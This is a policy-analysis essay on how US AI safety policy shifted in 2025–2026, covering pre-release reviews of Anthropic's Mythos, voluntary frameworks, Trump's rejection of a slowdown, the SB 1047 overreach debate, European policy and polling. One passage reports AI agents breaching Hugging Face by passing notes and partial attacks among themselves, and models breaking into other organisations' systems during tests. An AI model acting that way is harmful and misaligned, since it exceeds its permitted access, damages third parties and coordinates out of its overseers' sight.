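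Lutnick may have had other motives. The government was still in a dispute with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way. They had applied less scrutiny to OpenAI's comparable model in the spring, although OpenAI later complained that the government's reviews of its own model were unsustainable. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He later withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

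In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others accepted a more formal voluntary framework at the White House, which decided not to publish it. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and threaten national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would have to limit their employees' access to a model during its review, which could last up to 30 days. This could slow research as well as sales, since companies use unreleased models to build better ones.

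Officials appear to have left out open-weight models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary American review could hardly have bound Chinese developers anyway, but the omission makes it somewhat more credible to complain that the system burdens American companies and not their Chinese rivals.

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed Biden's order, predicted that Trump's arrangement would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome". Sacks had warned in May that this might happen. His side's resistance to written rules may have contributed to it, because officials had to improvise without a settled procedure when Amazon raised its concerns.

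### Had safety returned?

In May, Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that officials had discovered that safety concerns were more than the "hand-wringing" Vance had mocked in Paris. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) called the June order a sign of a "fundamental shift".

CSIS disagreed, writing that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". Participation was voluntary, Trump had weakened the order after technology executives complained, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to CAISI's tests. The order's first sentence also credits America's lead to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation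 and Security* (2026) likewise listed the order alongside the repeal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies as part of one continuous effort.

The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) took a middle position, describing "a small but meaningful shift" that depended on companies' cooperation and on the government having enough experts. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. The federal agency that protects civilian networks had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200.

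CSIS was right about the text of the order, but Lutnick's letter and the August framework show that the government's control over new models had grown considerably in practice. The purpose of testing had also narrowed, with officials citing the threat of cyberattacks and hostile states much more than the fear that people might lose control of AI. Some of what safety advocates had asked for returned as national security measures, without the public standards that many of them also wanted.

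### Did Mythos move the policy?

The sequence of events suggests that Anthropic's Mythos prompted the return to safety testing. Officials began discussing pre-release reviews within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and Hassett named Mythos when he explained the plan. Relations with China had seen no comparable change. Beating China was still an "existential priority" for the White House in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

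Staffing and politics had also changed. Sacks, a leading opponent of regulation, had left his White House post just before Mythos appeared and was no longer involved in day-to-day decisions. His ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave too, and influence was passing to Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). The midterm elections were approaching, voters were uneasy about AI, and more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking for mandatory tests. One source told Axios that, before Mythos came out, the cyber office had begun work on a testing framework for AI used by government (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*).

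Mythos was probably the main cause, but these other changes contributed. None of them was an easing of competition with China, which supports the limited conclusion that the rivalry did not determine American policy on safety. The same administration dismissed pre-release review in 2025 and set up a form of it in 2026, while facing the same rival.

The rivalry with China may still have influenced the policy, though it may have affected how strict the policy was more than whether there was one. Officials had a reason to act because they feared China would soon have its own equivalent of Mythos, while Trump had a reason to keep the measure voluntary because of the fear of losing the lead.

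### The September argument about slowing down

During the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its researchers traced the breach to agents that left one another notes and shared partly finished attacks. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents were closer to loss of control than anything the June order was designed to address.

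On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that companies and governments could find and reduce the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that safety techniques had to stay ahead of capabilities. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Four months earlier, Musk had lobbied against even a voluntary review, and Altman had opposed compulsory vetting in 2025.

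Trump rejected the idea at once. He dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026)). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that regulation could let China overtake the United States and repeatedly declared that the country leading in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

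These reasons aren't very consistent. If the danger is a hoax, safety rules are pointless whether or not the US is competing with China. The China argument matters only to someone who thinks the rules might do some good and must weigh that against the risk of falling behind. Trump seemed to have made his decision already and used the China argument as one of several reasons for it.

Vance gave a different reason, which doesn't depend on China. He found it "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as Sunil reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). He had made the same regulatory capture argument in the Senate in 2024 and in Paris. But he added that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently.

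Before a G20 meeting in early September, an official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, even though the administration was debating whether to create one itself. The proposed body was modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks opposed it (Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026)).

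### Would China slow down too?

Trump's case against stricter rules assumes that China would carry on regardless. Amodei partly agreed and wanted to keep the chip controls and slow China's progress, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss the subject in Washington later that month. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

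Chinese officials had said for years that they wanted AI to be safe. China signed the declarations at Bletchley and Paris, and a week before the planned meeting its former ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. But it is hard to persuade a government to slow down alongside rivals who say they also intend to hold it back. The foreign ministry reacted to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

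The China specialist Samm Sacks thought a formal agreement at the meeting might be "near impossible", but said the two leaders could still help by acknowledging that AI was a risk to both countries. Trump showed little interest in doing that. Gold wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (25 September 2026) that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

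China's statements weaken Trump's argument a little. They suggest that China might respond to American restraint with some of its own, and he could test that in negotiations. But a government can praise safety without acting on it, and Chinese companies kept releasing powerful open models that anyone could modify. The United States also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. An official who distrusted Beijing could reasonably want inspections before agreeing to a joint slowdown.

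China's domestic policy is better evidence, because its regulators already impose safety rules on Chinese developers. The US could require a month of testing without a treaty or any trust in Xi. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against the US halting frontier development on its own than against the modest rules that Trump had mostly been refusing.

### After the November elections

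Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local contests, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), but the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

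In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would slow development itself, unlike the review in Trump's abandoned draft. Terry reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture".

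Members of Congress had meanwhile produced three serious bills on frontier AI: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the bill would in effect formalise what Trump's administration was already doing.

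The White House continued to prefer agreements with companies. On 3 December, the heads of its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The first goal is for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Less than three months earlier, Trump had called concern about AI's risks a hoax.

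## Whether different words from safety advocates would have changed the outcome

Critics of the AI safety movement predicted a backlash more than a year before the 2025 turn. In December 2023, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in her review of the year, Techdirt's *2023*, that the campaign about human extinction might backfire in 2024. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she wrote that it had. The two articles make a detailed case for the overreach explanation, and both appeared before DeepSeek released R1.

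### How the warnings may have backfired

Weiss-Blatt starts with two open letters from 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The letters brought their organisers fame and invitations to advise legislators, and safety groups then asked for very strict rules. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, worked with California state senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047. The bill's liability provisions surprised academics and start-up founders, who joined a coalition against it before Newsom vetoed it. She argues that doomers frighten people into supporting strict rules, and that those people later regret listening to them.

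Some of the proposals were as extreme as she says. The Center for AI Safety suggested banning open models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the main threshold at which Biden merely required a report. Meta's Llama 2 was already over that limit. So was DeepSeek's V3. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token, and V3 used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens:

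6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Such a ban would have stopped an American company from publishing the weights of a model like V3, which DeepSeek published freely. On this point, the critics' complaint and the China argument support each other. But the ban was a campaign group's proposal and was not part of SB 1047.

Anton Leicht, who writes about how safety policy could succeed, described the political damage in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* in February 2025. Leicht wrote that politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood about AI, so experts could recommend caution while explaining it. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and many saw safety as part of Biden-era regulation. Anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Yet few Democrats objected when Trump's officials turned against safety. Leicht thought the safety movement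 was close enough to the Democrats to attract retaliation but not close enough to benefit when they won.

Another critic, Landau-Taylor (2025), thinks the advocates' mistake was being too convincing. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, he argues that a government persuaded that AI is the key to humanity's future will develop it for its armed forces, as the United States has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. He points out that the founders of OpenAI were also inspired by people warning about superhuman AI.

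There is some evidence for this. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that in autumn 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". If Landau-Taylor is right, gentler wording would not have helped. Advocates would have had to keep quiet about how powerful AI might become, which would have left them little to warn about.

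### From SB 1047 to the White House

SB 1047 was a state bill that failed, so the overreach explanation works only if anger about the bill influenced federal policy. The most plausible way is through investors who fought the bill, supported Trump and then helped staff his administration.

The first part of this claim is well supported. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, calls Hendrycks the intellectual driving force behind the bill, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic one, describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against it as "public-facing, confrontational". But SB 1047 cannot have contributed to the firm's decision to enter politics, because Horowitz announced in December 2023 that the firm would fund candidates who shared its optimism about technology, and Wiener did not introduce the bill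 until February 2024. Biden's AI order, issued about a month before the announcement, may have contributed. *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that by July 2024 the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, mostly to one that represents the cryptocurrency industry.

When the firm's founders endorsed Trump in July 2024, they gave three main reasons: taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reports that Andreessen called Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains at 25 per cent "the final straw". The tax would have applied to people worth more than $100 million, and Andreessen predicted that it would end venture capital as a business. Earlier that month, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, had listed six complaints about the government without mentioning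 the extinction warnings. The complaints concerned, in order, blockchain companies, AI, banking, mergers, government contracts and the proposed tax.

Marc Andreessen's story about a White House meeting is probably the best evidence for the overreach explanation. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said the government would control two or three large AI companies and that there was no point in founding new ones. Asked what one does after such a meeting, he answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" (Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*). Some safety groups had asked for a strict licensing system, which could have had a similar effect. If the officials said what Andreessen reports and got the idea from safety advocates, the advocates helped push a very influential investor towards Trump.

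Both conditions are doubtful. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that Altman, who had also attended meetings with the administration, said he had never heard officials propose anything like it. Andreessen also had reason to dramatize the story, because he was explaining a political choice he had already made.

The investors gained influence after Trump won. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time helping Trump at Mar-a-Lago (Pringle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*). Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to advise Trump on AI (All Global News, *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*), and David Sacks was himself a venture capitalist.

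Sacks brought a strong dislike of safety advocates into government. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The next month he blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg 2025). Platformer quoted Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complaining that international work on AI governance maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". So these officials had the warnings in mind, though they made these remarks after the main decisions of 2025.

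But the investors' support came too late to explain why Trump promised to revoke Biden's order. He made the promise at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, before SB 1047 existed and about seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him pledging in the same sentence to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". The anger over SB 1047 can therefore help explain who wrote Trump's AI policy and how they talked about safety, but not his decision to revoke Biden's order.

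### Would the investors have opposed safety rules anyway?

Andreessen and Horowitz would probably have opposed AI safety rules however advocates had worded them, because they had money at stake. A rule that makes AI developers liable for disasters lowers the value of AI companies. The two also had large investments in cryptocurrency, and their complaints about its regulation had nothing to do with AI safety. The New York Review of Books noted that the passage of the Republican platform aimed at technology donors addresses cryptocurrency before AI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* argued that the investors' stated concern about AI had always been a cover for gaining access and power.

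Horowitz's behaviour suggests that AI safety was not decisive for him. Three months after endorsing Trump, he told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate (Fortune (2024)). He described the donation as a matter of personal friendship, but someone who thought Biden's AI policy threatened the country's future might have hesitated to help the vice president who had presented it to the world.

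Elon Musk's case shows that a technology investor could support Trump without having turned against safety. He was among Trump's biggest supporters, yet he had backed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). According to Weiss-Blatt, he had also supplied nearly 90 per cent of the funding for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

The companies' own change of mind also points to commercial motives. In 2023 they presented themselves as worried about safety and in favour of regulation, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. In May 2024, eight months before R1, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* reported that the belief that AI should reach the public quickly had become the "consensus reality of Silicon Valley". OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* says the industry drowned out the warnings by promoting a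 vision of prosperity through AI that also served its own finances.

A financial motive explains why investors opposed safety rules but not how hard they fought. Venture capitalists dislike many regulations without setting up campaign websites against them. SB 1047 gave them a specific threat to organise against, and talk of extinction made its supporters easy to mock. The advocates probably made their opponents more active, though most of those opponents would have opposed them anyway.

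### The G7, Britain and the European Union

Other rich democracies heard the same warnings in 2023 and also became less interested in safety, even without Trump or SB 1047. Kraus, who once worked for the safety group Center for AI Policy, traces the change through several international bodies up to August 2025.

In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct that encouraged companies to test models for biological dangers and the ability to copy themselves. The G7's June 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". The main dangers it mentions are strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology.

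American pressure is the simplest explanation for this, because the United States is a G7 member and the members issue such statements jointly. Governments already arguing with Trump about tariffs also had little reason to start another dispute over AI. But the G7 was mostly enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, so its caution in 2023 may have been a temporary reaction to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed. R1 may have added some urgency, but it isn't needed to explain anything in the statement.

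Britain's AI Security Institute changed less than its new name suggests. It kept testing models, and the government said the name would reflect its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government announced a new agreement with Anthropic at the same time. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the change because he considered the risk of extinction a distraction from these dangers. He thought the word "safety" had misled people into seeing the institutes as "hot-beds of concern about existential risk".

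The institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Trump's coalition particularly disliked that kind of work, so British ministers may well have made this change to accommodate Washington. Their hopes for economic growth at home better explain why they kept postponing an AI bill. They published a plan for exploiting AI's opportunities on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1.

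The loosening began earliest in the EU. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then it had a promising AI company, Mistral. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, reported to the EU that regulation especially burdened young technology companies. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law in the first half of 2025, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act.

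The French reversal happened more than a year before Trump's second term and R1, so neither can have caused it. Trump's officials later lobbied against the AI Act, adding pressure to a change already under way. Weiss-Blatt attributes Europe's regrets to AI panic, and she is right that the Future of Life Institute had pushed to include general-purpose models in the Act. But the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the extinction warnings, and Draghi complained about regulation of technology in general.

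The European case therefore supports economic competition as a cause more than it supports overreach or fear of China. The French, German and Italian governments wanted Europe to have a voice in "the global race of AI", and their companies were behind both American and Chinese ones. European governments also became less keen on new rules, but unlike the United States, they did not describe the people who wanted those rules as an enemy.

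### State laws in 2025

California is a closer comparison because it faced the same Chinese competition as the federal government and had already fought over SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025, after R1's release, Newsom signed SB 53, another safety bill by Senator Wiener, which requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents. The sponsor, the governor and the rivalry with China were the same as in 2024, but SB 53 was milder, since SB 1047 would have given powers to outside auditors, according to the news site Mission Local.

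*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, October 2024) advised supporters of regulation to learn from SB 1047 and tailor their next attempts accordingly. SB 53 suggests that this worked. It is some of the best evidence that advocates' choices affect the outcome, though it is evidence about what they asked for more than the words they used. Newsom may also have been more willing to sign a safety law once Trump had abandoned the subject.

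The tradeoff was a fairly weak law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that no frontier company had met the threshold for reporting an incident when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

Not all Republican states opposed regulation, either. Kraus lists new AI laws in Texas and Utah, while Colorado's Democratic governor, who had signed a major AI law in 2024, came to support a federal ban on state AI laws. The Texas and Utah laws were not mainly about catastrophic risk, but they show that neither R1 nor being a Republican made politicians reject AI rules in general. The hostility in Washington therefore probably had a lot to do with the particular people in charge there.

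### What voters wanted

If the extinction warnings had turned the public against safety rules, or if DeepSeek's R1 had frightened people into wanting to race China, support for the rules should have fallen by mid-2025. In August 2023, 67 per cent of respondents to a Pew survey worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI, according to Governing.

Several later surveys asked people to choose between caution and speed, but some of the pollsters had views of their own. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for "a more cautious path", supplied a June 2024 poll to TIME and ran another two years later for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national security commission on AI and which has no obvious reason to discourage competition with China. Vigers and Lall's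 *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports the Gallup results, and Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* gives the fieldwork dates as 25 April to 5 May 2025. The table also includes Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and a university survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Date | Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
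|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | TIME | 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred care |
| April–May 2025 | Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even if that means fewer rules? | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
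| May 2025 | Axios | Americans | Should companies develop AI slowly and get it right, or quickly with some mistakes? | 77% to 23% for going slowly |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | 65% to 22% for required |

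The questions differ too much to measure a small change in opinion. Some of the wording also favours caution, because it mentions mistakes, which few people want. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which has almost universal support. But a large shift against safety rules would probably still be visible, and there is no sign of one. In the Annenberg survey, 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

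Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported similar support that October. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found weaker support in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Only 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, with Republicans more likely to say so (54 per cent) than Democrats (34 per cent). Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

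Most people apparently did not want to drop safety rules. In an April 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

Each party's confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI may partly have followed the change of president from Biden to Trump. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no such confidence, according to the Pew Research Center. By February 2026, Democrats were the more sceptical party (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*).

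The turn therefore came from officials and the people around them, not from voters. But voters made it easy, because hardly anyone was going to vote on AI and politicians could ignore a large majority's views on it. Leicht observed that AI safety did well when pollsters asked about it directly but did not appear among the issues people said mattered most.

### If the warnings had been milder

Trump would probably still have revoked Biden's order if safety advocates had warned in 2023 about cyberattacks and biological weapons but never about extinction. He and his party complained about censorship and left-wing ideas, which have more to do with bias and misinformation than with losing control of AI. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy organisation of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship on race and gender, Kraus reports. The Action Plan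 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidance on managing AI risks.

Biden's administration had already tried talking less about extinction. In London in November 2023, Harris asked her audience to consider an old man who loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she said, according to Fortune. Some advocates still recommend a change of emphasis, as in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A different emphasis may well win over some listeners, but switching to everyday harms such as discrimination would have given Trump's supporters more of what they disliked about Biden's policy.

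Milder warnings would probably have changed the language officials used as they turned away from AI safety. Sacks would have had fewer "doomers" to attack, and Vance would have had less reason to suspect regulatory capture.

Less alarming warnings could have hurt safety institutions, contrary to what the critics expect. Leicht credits safety advocates' meetings with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, for both the British institute and the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute to coincide with that summit. Without alarming warnings, the American institute, which Trump later renamed, might never have existed, and perhaps no body would have been ready to test Mythos-class models in 2026.

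Biden's binding reporting requirement was already modest, and describing it in more modest terms would hardly have saved it. At the state level, SB 53 suggests that a less demanding bill can succeed after a more demanding one has failed.

### If DeepSeek had not released R1

Trump argued for beating China in AI six months before DeepSeek released R1. Horowitz recalled him saying at their dinner that AI was "very scary" but that "if we don't win, China wins" (CryptoSlate's *Andreessen Horowitz founders break rank to endorse Trump*). That same month, the Washington Post reported that some of Trump's allies had drafted an executive order that would break sharply with Biden's approach (Fast Company's *How Biden’s AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump*). In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force concluded that Congress should not burden developers unless there was a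 clear and demonstrable risk, as Weiss-Blatt noted.

The revocation did not depend on R1, so Biden's reporting requirement would have ended anyway. But officials were still deciding what would replace Biden's policy when R1 arrived, so R1 probably made the Action Plan more urgent in tone. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the January replacement order a "placeholder" until the administration could develop a full strategy (Fortune (2025)).

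The AI Safety Institute might have been worse off without R1, because having an impressive Chinese model to examine gave the government one more reason to keep the institute's staff.

### If Harris had won

A different president would have been more likely than any other change to prevent the turn. The Democratic platform promised to invest in the AI Safety Institute, according to Context, and Harris had spent much of 2023 presenting Biden's AI policy. She would have had no reason to revoke the order or to send a vice president to Paris to mock concern about safety.

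Harris would still have competed with China. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* quoted her saying in a debate that the country must "win the race on AI, on quantum computing". It expected either candidate to keep using export controls. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) predicted that either administration would make keeping America's lead a central aim. After R1, officials under Harris would surely have talked more about China, but probably as Biden's officials did, treating competition as a reason to control chips and test models rather than to stop talking about safety.

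It is harder to judge what a different Republican president would have done. The party's platform promised to repeal Biden's order, but Trump had made that promise first, and another candidate might have cared less about it. Someone without Trump's ties to technology investors might also have appointed officials less hostile to AI safety.

Harris would have made less difference to binding rules. She could have kept the reporting requirement, but only Congress could pass a broad AI law, and it had not done so under Biden. Some powerful Democrats also opposed strict rules. Nancy Pelosi and Newsom had both opposed SB 1047. Harris had long-standing ties to technology leaders in California, and Horowitz was already planning his donation.
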